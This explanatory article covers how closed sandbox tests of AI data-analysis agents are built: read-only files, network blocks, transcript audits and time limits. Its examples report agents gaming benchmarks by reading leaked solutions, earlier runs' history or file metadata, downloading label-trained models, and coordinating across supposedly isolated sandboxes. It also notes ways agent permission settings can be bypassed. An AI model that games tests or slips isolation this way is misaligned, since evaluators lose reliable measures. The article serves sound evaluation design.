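# Testing AI agents on data analysis in closed sandboxes: how the tests are built and what their results show

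## What a closed data-analysis test is

A closed data-analysis test measures how well an AI agent does the work of a data analyst. The evaluator puts a question and some data files in a sealed computing environment, keeps the correct answer outside it, and scores the agent's final answer. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code or calls a tool, receives the result, and chooses its next step until it submits an answer. The test is closed in that the agent can read the data but not change them, cannot search the web, and gets no advice on method.

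*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for running such tests, describes an analysis task as one or more datasets plus a question the agent must answer by analysing them in code. The agent may use any valid procedure, such as a significance test, a regression or a causal model. The main difficulty is verifying that the answer came from the data, since a correct answer does not by itself show that it did.

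### One run, from prompt to score

One example is the medical task in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), by Eddie Yang of Purdue University. The agent receives a table of 20,000 synthetic health records, one row per person, with a codebook that explains the columns and a small file of task details. The columns cover demographics, insurance, laboratory results and clinic visits before the study began, then an exposure (labeled only "Exposure X" in the plainest version), then visits and medications during follow-up, and finally whether the person developed cancer of the pharynx, part of the throat.

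Yang mainly asks for a yes or no on whether the exposure affects the disease, and for an adjusted odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds ratio divides the odds of illness among exposed people by the odds among unexposed people, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 20 in 1,000 unexposed people fall ill, an odds ratio of 1.85 implies that about 36 in 1,000 exposed people do. "Adjusted" means that the comparison allows for other differences between the two groups, such as age.

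The harness is the program that runs the model, gives it tools and records what it does. It begins each run by opening a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment, usually a container, that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Yang's sandbox contains the named files as read-only inputs and some statistical software, and it has no web access. The harness then passes the prompt to the model. After that the run is unguided, and the agent can inspect the table, fit models and check their robustness in any order.

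Yang built the data so that the result depends on which variables the agent adjusts for. Adjusting for demographics and for clinical measures taken before the exposure recovers the true harmful effect, an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. Also adjusting for follow-up visits and medication gives a smaller number, and one way of doing so can even make the exposure look harmless or protective. These measurements come after the exposure, and the exposure may have changed them, so adjusting for them can remove part of the effect the agent is trying to measure. The codebook gives the timing, so an agent that reads it carefully has the information to avoid this mistake.

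The agent finishes by writing its answer in a fixed format, with the odds ratio, a confidence interval, the yes or no, its preferred statistical model and a short account of the method. The evaluator holds the answer key. Here the correct answer is yes, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, which follows from how Yang generated the records. A benchmark would mark the agent's answer pass or fail, but Yang reports the share of "yes" answers and the average odds ratio across runs. Each agent had five runs on each version of the task, with ten independently generated datasets.

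Each run leaves a transcript of the tool calls, code and outputs, plus the model's reasoning text where the provider reveals it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates two jobs that "harness" often covers: running the model as an agent and running the test around it. It also points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and its harness together. The same model can therefore score differently when it is given different tools.

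*Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement outside health records, for twelve problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Only files marked as public enter the sandbox, the agent works offline, and the grader runs on the host machine after the agent finishes. The team chose problems that already have solutions, so an agent with web access might find a method instead of devising one.

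### Three routes to the same answer

If a run ends with "yes" and 1.86, the agent may have reached those answers the way the evaluator wants, by fitting a sensible model to the supplied data and reading off the result.

The agent may also have found the answer in a stray copy of the key, a web page with the solution, or files from another run. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described this as solution contamination, where an agent solves a task using information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that the real situation wouldn't offer. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) adds environment variables and file metadata to the places an evaluator should check.

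A model can also draw on its memory, meaning whatever it learned in training. Sometimes that includes the test itself, which CAISI treats as a separate problem called training-data contamination, but more often it is general knowledge. No model could have memorised the odds ratio in Yang's synthetic records before the paper appeared, though the figure is now published and later models may train on it. But in one version of the task, Yang keeps the numbers and calls the exposure alcohol, and a model trained on any medical text can answer "yes" to the yes-or-no question without opening the table.

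Depending on the questions, agents can answer many of them from memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, each with its data. Agents running Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data files and 83% of the time without them. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene that was the correct answer from the data. The agent reported that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

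Some correct answers don't fit neatly under one route. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* quotes a model that could not read a chart, found that the dataset held only two countries, and guessed Colombia. It used the data, in a sense, but only to improve its chance of guessing correctly. This is one reason to ask for a number as well as a yes or no, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but rarely on a number.

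### Why the answer does not show its route

Zhang and Li put the problem into notation. Call the task *x* and the data *E*. At each step *i* the agent runs some code $u_i$ and gets back an observation $o_i$. After *n* steps it gives an answer *a*:

$$o_i = \mathrm{Exec}(u_i, E), \qquad a = \pi_\theta(x, u_1, o_1, \ldots, u_n, o_n)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. In the health-records case, *x* is the prompt, *E* is the supplied files, $u_i$ might be a command that fits a regression, and $o_i$ the table of coefficients it returns. The evaluator compares *a* with the key, $c^*$.

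The data can influence the answer only through the observations. Memory acts through $\theta$, which is present at every step, including the choice of which code to run. The score depends on whether *a* matches $c^*$, and they can match whether the answer relied entirely on the observations or not at all.

The same formula assumes that the agent can find only *E*. If someone has left a copy of the key in the working folder, the observations also depend on that copy, and the second route is open. Sealing the sandbox closes that route, but it cannot change $\theta$, because $\theta$ is the model under test.

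Zhang and Li prove that the transcript of a run cannot alone show whether the agent was following the data. For any run, we can imagine two agents that take the same steps and reach the same answer on the original data, but only one of them changes its answer when the effect in the data is reversed. An evaluator who has only the original run has the same evidence about both agents and must give them the same mark, although only one was following the data.

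This follows from logic and would hold for a human student too, but it doesn't show how common the second kind of agent is. If an agent never opened the table, the transcript rules out that its answer came from the data. But a transcript can't confirm that the answer did come from the data, since an agent may run a good regression and then give the answer it would have given anyway. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, an evaluator has to change something and run the agent again, for instance on versions of the data in which the evidence is missing or reversed.

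### What evaluators claim from such tests

Evaluators draw at least three different conclusions from these tests, and the same restrictions do not serve all of them equally.

The most common claim made from a score on these tests is that the agent can analyse data. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent cannot succeed on the test without that capability. By "the test" they mean the whole procedure, including the files the agent can reach, the tools, the feedback and the scoring rule. The condition can fail even if the agent breaks no rules, for example when a permitted web search turns up the solution.

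A different kind of claim is that an agent has a certain habit of reasoning. Yang, for example, claims that some agents keep searching, or settle on a different statistical model, when a result goes against what they already treat as likely. The evaluator changes only one thing and compares the runs, with the restrictions serving as experimental controls. How the runs differ matters more here than whether a single answer is correct.

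Finally, evaluators sometimes claim that the agent did not rely on outside knowledge. The lack of a web connection does not establish this. The agents in Zhang and Li's study had no web or retrieval tools, and an audit of all 2,944 runs flagged no access outside the sandbox. The agents produced the 83% result without data under these same restrictions.

The claim also needs to be made more precise before anyone tests it. A good analyst brings a lot of outside knowledge to a table of health records, such as the rule against adjusting for things that happen after the exposure. The evaluator usually wants to exclude only knowledge of the answer. Zhang and Li therefore check whether the answer still changes when the evidence changes, and do not penalise prior knowledge as such.

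| Restriction | "The agent can analyse data" | "The agent has this habit of reasoning" | "The agent did not rely on outside knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only files and a clean workspace for each run | Helps: the agent cannot alter the data or copy an earlier run | Helps: every run starts from the same evidence | No effect on memory |
| No web access | Helps: the agent cannot look up a solution | Helps: runs do not differ by what a search happened to find | Partial: closes the web, leaves memory |
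| Answer key and grader outside the sandbox | Helps: the agent cannot copy the key | Helps: the agent cannot steer towards a known target | No effect on memory |
| Newly generated data | Helps: the model has not memorised the number | Helps: the evaluator knows which analysis is right | Partial: general beliefs about the subject remain |
| No guidance on method | Mixed: tests the choice of method, but a misread question can pass for lack of skill | Needed: a prescribed method leaves no choice to observe | Hinders: leaves more decisions open to memory |

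The claims in the bottom row are in tension. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes, which seems right for a test of skill. Yang's medical prompt is looser. It opens with the question of whether the exposure is "associated with" the cancer, and the request for the agent's best causal interpretation appears only in the rules at the end. This looseness is useful in a study of habits because it gives the agent room to choose, but it would be a flaw in a test of skill, where an agent could lose marks for competently answering a slightly different question.

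### Where the design comes from

Hiding the answer from the analyst is a much older practice than testing AI agents. Machine learning uses it in prediction contests, which *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes as having three parts: public training data, competitors who share a task, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they cannot access. A famous example is the Netflix Prize, which paid a million dollars in 2009 for better predictions of film ratings, and the company Kaggle runs such contests as a business. The scores themselves can leak the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that a competitor who submits repeatedly learns a little about the hidden labels each time, so Kaggle bases its final ranking on a part of the test set that it does not use for the public scores. Yang's agents get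 one session and no score, so they cannot learn the answers this way.

Blind analysis comes from physics, and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines it as a measurement made without looking at the answer. It is meant to keep honest researchers from ending their checks once a result agrees with what they expect. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) applies a version of it to agents by freezing their analysis before a final run on new hidden truths. Yang's test uses less of the method. It hides the answer key, but the agent can see an odds ratio after every regression and can keep fitting models until one looks right.

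## Read-only files and separate workspaces

An agent learns about its dataset by opening files, so building a closed test starts with deciding which files the sandbox contains, which of them the agent can change, and what happens to the files it creates. DSGym, the testing framework from Nie and colleagues, has one of the clearest designs for this, and other benchmarks use much the same components.

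### How the files reach the agent

The evaluator first has to sort the files, because a benchmark task often starts as a folder that mixes the data with a worked solution, a grading program and the answer key. Avanesyan and colleagues decide which files are public by labelling each one as training data, test input, auxiliary material or ground truth. Their harness uses a list of files to include rather than a list of files to exclude, so a solution file that nobody has labelled stays out.

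Sorting the files an agent may see from those it may not is harder when the benchmark is older and its folders weren't organised for agents. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which tests agents alongside simulated researchers, reuses questions from BixBench, a computational biology benchmark that supplies a bundle of files with each question. The conversion exports the permitted inputs and leaves out the reference notebooks and any annotation fields that contain answers. A task does not count as ready until the role of every file is clear. The conversion also records a hash of the files, a short fingerprint computed from their contents, so that someone can later check that two runs used the same data.

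In DSGym, a manager container coordinates the evaluation and creates a fresh worker container at the start of each run. It attaches the dataset to the worker as a read-only volume, adds a separate writable workspace, and begins passing the agent's code to the worker. The worker runs a Jupyter kernel, the process that executes code in a data-science notebook, so variables, fitted models and intermediate files survive from one step to the next. When the agent submits, DSGym takes the answer out of the worker and scores it in a clean, independent process.

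The read-only volume keeps agents from overwriting the original data. Analysts often drop rows, recode missing values and save the result, sometimes over the original file. If an agent overwrote the file and later reloaded it, it would be analysing a different dataset from the one the answer key is based on. If several runs shared that copy, one overwrite would corrupt the data for all of them. On a read-only volume the save fails, so the agent has to put its cleaned table in the workspace. It can still clean the table badly, but that mistake is part of its analysis and affects only its own run.

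The fresh worker keeps out traces of other runs. Such traces can inflate scores, as Anthropic found when Claude read the history of earlier attempts. They can also create false agreement between runs. If the second of Yang's repeated runs could open a regression table left by the first, the two answers might agree only because one agent had copied the other. DSGym can execute hundreds of runs in parallel, so it also has to separate simultaneous runs.

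Scoring in a clean process stops the agent's session from interfering with the grader. An agent may redefine functions or alter libraries as it works, so a grader run in the same Python session could give the wrong score even if no one meant to cheat.

*The AI Neuroscientist* (2026), a Yale project on analysing brain recordings, uses the same arrangement. Its containers for code-writing agents hold only the task inputs, which are read-only, and a writable output folder. They contain no labels, reference code or files from other runs.

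An evaluator who uses disposable workspaces must save anything worth keeping before they are deleted. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for chip-design code, reports that none of its 56 official run records kept the design that the harness had scored, because the harness had written each design to a temporary folder. This contradicted the paper's claim that others could reproduce the results.

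### An answer inside a readable file

Read-only access stops an agent from changing a file, but not from reading an answer stored in it. Shao and colleagues describe a programming task whose container held both the correct solution and the hidden tests. The agent found them, submitted the solution and used the tests to confirm it. Making those files read-only would not have prevented this, since the agent only needed to read them.

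Sometimes the evaluator has to supply a file that may contain the answer. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce published results from the Large Hadron Collider by running their own simulations. Agents need the original paper because it describes the analysis, but its figures and tables may also show the target numbers. The harness keeps the reference values and the evaluation code out of the workspace, and the prompt tells the agent not to take values from the paper. Since file permissions cannot enforce that instruction, a language model reads each run's files and transcript to check where the numbers came from. It judged 364 runs and marked 6% as fabricated, a label that covers both invented and copied values.

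*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. The study asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy, and varied how much of the original material each agent received. When the folder contained the published results table, two runs of the Codex agent matched at least 95.8% of the numbers on two separate measures, while other runs came close to zero. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the successful runs had recovered the original estimation routine and its rounding. This is plausible, but because the table was in the folder, the file setup does not rule out copying.

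### File names, old summaries and the canonical writer

Anyone could have found the leaks above by opening the files. Zhang and Li ran into two that were much easier to miss. They compare answers on original and edited data, which works only if the evidence is the only difference between the versions. An agent that learns about an edit some other way might undo it, or might follow it because it has guessed the purpose of the test.

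During development, one agent learned from a file name in a gzip header that the data contained a swap. Gzip, a common compression format, can store a file's original name, and renaming the compressed file does not change the stored name. If an evaluator compresses a table called "alleles_swapped.csv" and then gives the compressed file a neutral name, an ordinary command for identifying file types can still print the old one.

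The single-cell files had a different problem because their format, h5ad, stores a table of gene activity in individual cells together with results already computed from it. Suppose an evaluator swaps the values of two genes so that the table shows PAX7 instead of PECAM1 as the marker of a cell type. A summary saved before the edit can still list PECAM1. If the agent answers PECAM1, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent ignored the data or read the old summary.

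Zhang and Li fixed both problems with a program they call a canonical writer, which rewrites every file in one standard way. It removes the saved analysis results and the precomputed statistics for each gene, but keeps the activity tables and cell descriptions. It also gives each compressed table a standard header with the file's current name and a timestamp of zero. An h5ad file can hold several copies of the activity data, including the raw counts, so each gene edit has to change every copy.

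The original data go through the same writer as the edited data. Otherwise the edited files would lack summaries that the originals still had, and a change in the agent's answer might come from the missing summaries instead of the changed evidence.

Someone still has to decide what the writer should remove. For example, it keeps the embeddings, which are coordinates that place similar cells near one another and usually come from the same gene activity. Embeddings describe whole cells, so they are unlikely to reveal that two genes have been swapped. Keeping them would be riskier if an edit changed hundreds of genes at once.

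Names can also lead an agent to an answer it remembers. To stop agents from recognising the studies they were reproducing, Alizadeh and colleagues had three research assistants remove titles, author names and other identifying details by hand. The team then gave Claude Code the original papers and asked it to search the cleaned folders. It found details the assistants had missed: author names in file paths, identifiers in file names and links to personal repositories. This supports running an automated search as well as a manual one.

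### Hidden folders and the transcript audit

Some evaluators keep runs apart with folder permissions. Zhang and Li give each run a fresh sandbox at a random path, under a parent folder that the agent cannot list. Unix-like systems separate permission to list a folder from permission to pass through it, so an agent can open its own files, whose full path it knows, but gets an error if it tries to list the parent folder. To open another run's files, it would have to guess a long random name.

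This works as long as the names stay secret. A path can leak through a log or a list of running programs, and an agent that runs under the account that owns the parent folder could give itself back permission to list that folder. A container that never mounts the other folders avoids both problems, because those folders have no path inside the sandbox.

Zhang and Li also audited their 2,944 runs afterwards for signs that an agent had looked for material outside its workspace, and flagged none of the runs. The audit covered 16,091 tool calls, between five and six per run on average. They searched every transcript for paths to other runs' workspaces, to the stored data versions and to their own project files, which contained the answer keys. They also looked for attempts to move up to a parent folder, searches of the whole file system, benchmark answer material and signs of network use.

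A count of zero flagged runs still allows for a small rate of violations. If each run independently had a probability $p$ of containing a violation that the audit would catch, the largest $p$ that still gives at least a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,944 runs satisfies

$$(1-p)^{2944} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.001$$

So the violation rate could be as high as about one run in a thousand. If the audit catches only half of violations, that limit doubles to about one in five hundred. These figures are rough because many runs share a model and a task, so they aren't independent. Even so, detectable snooping is very unlikely to explain much of the 83% accuracy that the Claude agents reached without data.

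An audit that searches for suspicious paths finds commands that name another run's folder or scan the whole disk. It can miss a script that builds the path from fragments as it runs, or one that follows a link with a harmless-looking name. It is also unlikely to catch leaks inside permitted files. The agent that read the gzip header had opened a file from its own task folder, so a search for outside paths would not have flagged that run.

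A broader search can produce many false alarms that someone has to check. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build and improve agents, scans the mounted files, the model calls and the event log for strings that could indicate a leak, with settings that deliberately flag too much. The scan produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and a human reader found no real leak among them. Many came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for their own test cases. If an audit produces no hits, the runs may have been clean or the search terms may have been too narrow. Evaluators could test the search by planting a few violations in copies of the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

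Another approach is to check how the agent reached its answer. The grading prompt in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* tells a language model to rate leakage from 0 to 3, and lists as one warning sign a correct answer that the agent had no realistic path to. This could catch the gzip case if the transcript showed the agent reading the header and then answering without doing the analysis. It would be less likely to catch an agent that found the leak and then ran a plausible analysis anyway.

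### Configuration files and operating systems

A paper may report that agents "could not" access certain files when they were only told not to. The prompt for another experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues includes a rule against modifying the source data folders. Agents usually follow such instructions, but a badly written script can still overwrite a file by accident.

Settings in the agent's own software are stronger. In their reproduction experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used these settings to turn off web search, outside downloads and access to the rest of the computer. They print the configuration for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It allows any shell command and any file read or edit, with exceptions that include the two built-in web tools, shell commands that begin with "curl", "wget" or "fetch", and several files that hold passwords or keys.

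Rules like these work only if they match the request. A Python script can download a page without calling curl, and the rule is then checked against a command that begins with "python". The exceptions also don't mention the folders for the other experimental conditions. The settings file is in the project folder, where its rules allow edits, so the listed exceptions don't stop an agent from rewriting the rules.

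The same file does turn on Claude Code's built-in sandbox for shell commands, which relies on the operating system and should close some of these gaps. The printed file only switches the sandbox on, so how many gaps it closes depends on the default settings. The results suggest indirectly that Claude Code did not often find the archived code for itself. It reproduced every coefficient exactly when it had the original analysis code, but without the code, its average rate of exact matches on all the reported quantities stayed below 1%.

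The operating system blocks any attempt to write to a read-only mount, whichever program makes it, so the agent's software does not need to recognise such attempts. The evaluator can still make mistakes, such as mounting a folder one level too high, but has only one list of mounts to check.

*GateTruth* shows both kinds of protection in one study. Its file-reading tool was supposed to stay within a set boundary, but it had no list of permitted files and checked only that a path stayed inside the sandbox. An audit of the 56 transcripts found that two models had read the tasks' public test programs, five times in total. The tool could not expose the hidden values that decided the score, because the harness kept them out of the sandbox and added them only at scoring time.

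The same setup was also too strict, because agents received no list of the available files and had to guess their names. Only 30 of 110 attempts to read a file succeeded, and in 38 of the 56 runs the agent never read a file. A low score here may partly reflect bad luck in guessing file names, so a test of analytic skill should at least let the agent list its own folder.

### Checks for a published file setup

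- Does the harness work from a list of files to include, and can readers see that list?
- Does the operating system refuse changes to the data, or does the protection depend on the prompt or the agent's own settings?
- Does every run start without files, saved memories or settings from earlier runs?
- Did the evaluators look for answers inside the permitted files, including file names, compressed headers and saved summaries?
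- If the study compares edited data versions, did every version, including the original, go through the same writer?
- What did the transcript audit search for, and did anyone test it on a planted violation?
- Did the evaluators keep the submitted files and hashes of the inputs, so that someone else can score the runs again?

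## No web access, fixed software and time limits

Besides providing the files, the evaluator has to decide whether the agent can use the web or extra software, and how much computing power and time it gets. Each of these choices can change the agent's score even if it reasons about the data equally well.

### Why evaluators cut the network

An agent with web access can look up published solutions, so Avanesyan and colleagues keep agents offline in StemBench, their set of science problems.

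The best measurements of the effect come from coding benchmarks, whose tasks are often real bugs that developers have already fixed in public. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub, a code-hosting site, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of these tasks, about two thirds. The original score did not show which tasks it could solve without copying.

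Jain measured a similar drop for Cursor, which makes coding agents, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. After Jain restricted internet access and removed the code's revision history, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain made both changes at once, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from restricting internet access alone. They suggest that internet access can exaggerate progress between model generations, because some newer models are better at finding existing answers.

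Web access could compromise some data-analysis tests more than others. Zhang and Li's single-cell questions come from published studies, so a search could turn up the paper that states the answer. Yang's synthetic records had no published answer at the time, but an agent that searched for alcohol and throat cancer might have reported findings from the medical literature instead of results from the table.

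### Closing the web and keeping the model

An agent usually can't work completely offline, because the model runs on its provider's servers and the harness has to contact it at every step. In StemBench, this exchange happens outside the sandbox, and the container that runs the agent's code has no network connection.

Other agents are complete programs that contact the model themselves. If the evaluator puts the whole program in the sandbox, the sandbox needs one outside connection, to the model. Dan and colleagues allow connections only to the model's hostname while the agent is working. They also turn off web tools that run outside the sandbox. If a model provider offers web search, for example, the search runs on the provider's machines and the results arrive over the allowed connection.

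Zhang and Li had to close three agents, each built differently:

- **Claude Code** kept only six tools, which run shell commands and read, write, edit and find files. This left out its web tools.
- **Codex**, OpenAI's coding agent, has many features that can reach the web or carry information from one run to the next. Zhang and Li turned these off by name, including web search, browsers, apps and memories. They then checked every Codex transcript and found only shell commands, file edits and messages.
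- **Biomni**, a biomedical agent, has its own tools and reference documents. Zhang and Li removed its large data collection and blocked name resolution, the step that turns a hostname into a numeric address, for every host except the model's. Programs that Biomni started also received the address of a proxy, a relay server for web traffic, that did not work.

Zhang and Li describe a network-level block only for Biomni. Claude Code could still run scripts from the shell, and the main evidence that its sandbox was closed is that the transcript audit found no sign of network use.

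Test designers must decide separately whether to allow package installation, since a command such as "pip install" downloads from a public registry. Jain's stricter setup allows a fixed list of registries and blocks everything else, while StemBench blocks the registries too and installs its packages in advance. Blocking all network access can break ordinary code for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. Some libraries download reference files on first use, and an agent that isn't told the network is missing may spend its time on failed downloads. When Dan and colleagues repaired their benchmark, they added facts about the environment to five task descriptions, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a dependency.

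A sandbox's isolation can also fail outright. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined a case where OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated sandboxes coordinated through an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. An evaluator therefore needs both the sandbox's settings and evidence, such as a log of attempted connections, that the isolation held during the runs.

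### Web access with a log and a blocklist

Evaluators can also leave the web open, record what agents do there and block sites that hold the answers. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) chose this approach in *Agent in a Bottle* because their agents need online resources. Each agent has to cheaply label millions of items, such as product listings, and may download software or small models to help. All its web traffic goes through a proxy that logs each request and blocks addresses known to host the test datasets or models trained on their labels.

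After the runs, a language model read the logs, transcripts and remaining files, and judged 59 of the 60 runs clean. In the other run, the agent had knowingly downloaded a model trained partly on the labelled test dataset, from a site that the blocklist did not cover. Sonthalia and colleagues extended the list and repeated the run. The download was easy to detect because the agent mentioned it in its final report. Otherwise, the judge has to recognise such a download among all the other requests in the log.

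A complete blocklist is hard to write, partly because a page can help an agent without stating the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. At the mildest level, a search returns addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the second, it returns pages that reveal context for the question, and at the third, pages that state the answer. An agent that learns only the benchmark's name may still use it to search for the context or the answer.

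For this kind of reason, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 86.81% to 86.57% in the model's system card, the document that reports its test results. An improved check had flagged 11 "unintended solutions". Anthropic updated its blocklist and ran those problems again with the leaks removed, and the model still answered 8 of them correctly. The correction to this search test was tiny, but on a test of data analysis, a single leaked results table could supply the whole answer.

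### What an offline test leaves out

Analysts rarely receive every file they need in one folder. For *WebDS*, Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026) held eight interviews with journalists, data scientists and other experts about their work with data, then wrote 870 tasks that use 29 websites. In one task, the agent must find figures on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website and calculate the average number of people who fell ill in each period. An offline test with supplied files does not measure whether an agent can choose a suitable dataset or notice that a newer version exists.

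*WebDS* has one version that uses live websites, which may change between runs, and another that uses frozen copies of some of the sites, kept in containers. In the frozen version, agents still have to search for the data, but they all search the same pages. The best agent completed about 13% of tasks, compared with about 90% for people. The published scores are less useful now because that agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

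Offline agents also cannot look up manuals and papers, as analysts do while they work. One StemBench problem asks the agent to estimate the magnetic field and other properties of the Sun's surface from measurements of polarised light. The agent must also write its own physical model of the light. The task description points it to the published solar-physics literature, but the agent cannot open that literature, so it has to remember the equations. A low score might therefore reflect a forgotten formula rather than poor analysis.

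A local library could solve part of this problem. Eight of the StemBench problems come with selected papers and notes that an agent could search offline, but Avanesyan and colleagues left this library off in the runs they report. *HEP-Ex-Bench* allows web access while agents develop their analysis, because it scores them on new hidden truths.

### Fixed software

Two agents can get different results from the same code if they have different versions of a library. The Python library scikit-learn, for example, raised the default number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100 in version 0.22. Zhang and Li avoid this by fixing the version of every analysis library, so that Biomni, which needs its own Python environment, uses the same versions as the other agents.

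A fixed set of packages also favours the methods those packages support. The image for the solar problem includes tools for gradient boosting and neural networks, so an agent can fit either in a few lines. An agent that prefers a method from a missing package must write it from scratch or use a different one. This matters particularly when studying which methods agents tend to choose. If nine agents in ten choose logistic regression, the evaluator needs to know whether the alternatives would have run. Publishing the list of packages helps, and so does running a few reasonable analyses in the image before the test.

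The agent's tools are another part of the fixed software. StemBench defines six:

- a shell for running commands;
- a Python tool for running code;
- a data explorer that reports a file's shape and summary statistics without copying the file into the conversation;
- a search tool for the local library;
- a reader for documents in that library;
- a checker that reports missing files and format errors in a submission, but never the score.

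The library was switched off in the reported runs, so agents had only the other four. The checker helps the test measure skill because it lets an agent fix a misnamed file before submitting. Without it, some low scores would reflect formatting mistakes.

### Time and token limits

Each StemBench run ends after one hour, a million tokens or 200 messages, whichever comes first. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If time runs out, the grader scores whatever submission exists. Avanesyan and colleagues therefore tell agents to produce a valid submission early and then improve it.

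The one-hour time limit affected some models much more than others. It stopped 14 of 36 runs by MiMo V2.5 and 15 of 36 by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 2 of 36 by Gemini 3.7 Flash. Avanesyan and colleagues point out that the hour includes delays at the model's provider. A model on a busy server gets less working time than the same model on a fast one, so the score partly measures the provider's speed. We can't tell from the counts how much the stopped runs would have gained from more time.

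One small experiment tested longer limits on the task of identifying the particle sprays that top quarks produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, scored between 0.65 and 0.93 in three runs under the standard limits and about 0.94 in all three runs with two and a half hours, two million tokens and 500 messages. Set to reason briefly, it scored about 0.80 under both sets of limits because it stopped early anyway. These results fit the idea that the standard limits cut some runs short. But the longer runs also reached the model through a different connection, and a fault with the graphics processor may have slowed the work, so Avanesyan and colleagues do not credit the improvement to the extra time.

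*Agent in a Bottle* has more evidence on token limits. Agents had ten hours and five million tokens, with tools to check how much remained. The token limit stopped 21 of the 60 runs, eight of them before they had produced the required output file. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 runs without enforcing the limit, and some agents improved a great deal. Claude Opus 5's average score on detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But 47 of the 60 runs still scored below the same model labelling items one at a time, compared with 48 before. Even the large gains may be partly luck, because the team repeated only runs that had hit the limit, and a second attempt at an unlucky run tends to go better.

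Token limits are also hard to compare between studies. StemBench adds up all the tokens the model reads and writes. The model normally rereads the conversation at every step, so if the conversation averages 20,000 tokens, about 50 steps use up the million. Sonthalia and colleagues instead charge

$$c = t_{\mathrm{in}} + \tfrac{1}{10}\,t_{\mathrm{cache}} + 2\,t_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $t_{\mathrm{in}}$ is new input, $t_{\mathrm{cache}}$ is input that the provider has already processed and stored, and $t_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the model's output. Rereading costs only a tenth as much here, so the same 50 steps might use little more than a tenth of a million. A paper that gives a token limit should therefore also explain how it counts them.

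Whether a time limit is fair depends on what the test is meant to show. A company that needs an analysis within the hour has good reason to count a late answer as a failure. An evaluator who wants to know which statistical model an agent tends to choose should set the limit high enough that few runs reach it, because an agent short of time may skip robustness checks it would otherwise run.

### Memory and processing power

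Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect of hardware by running the same Claude model and harness on the same tasks with six resource settings. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than with the strictest setting, which stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

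Up to about three times the recommended resources, fewer containers crashed, but scores did not clearly improve because most of the rescued runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents began to succeed with methods that tighter limits had ruled out. On a task that involved fitting a Bayesian network, a type of probability model, some AI models began by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container ran out of memory during the installation. Other AI models avoided the problem by writing the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. The memory limit therefore affected which approach looked better.

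On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark with lighter tasks, five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. Memory probably also matters more in some data-analysis tests than in others. A table of 20,000 health records fits easily in any modern computer's memory, but StemBench supplies up to 12 gigabytes of data on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. An agent that loaded all 12 gigabytes and then made two full copies would need 36 gigabytes, more than the machine has.

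Anthropic recommends that evaluators guarantee each container a set amount of memory and set a higher memory limit at which the system stops it, so that a brief spike in memory use does not end a run. It also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the setups match.

### How much the harness matters

Published estimates of the harness effect differ widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. If the two harnesses handled web access differently, that could explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it, because Jain found that the slightly newer Opus 4.6 lost less than a point without web access.

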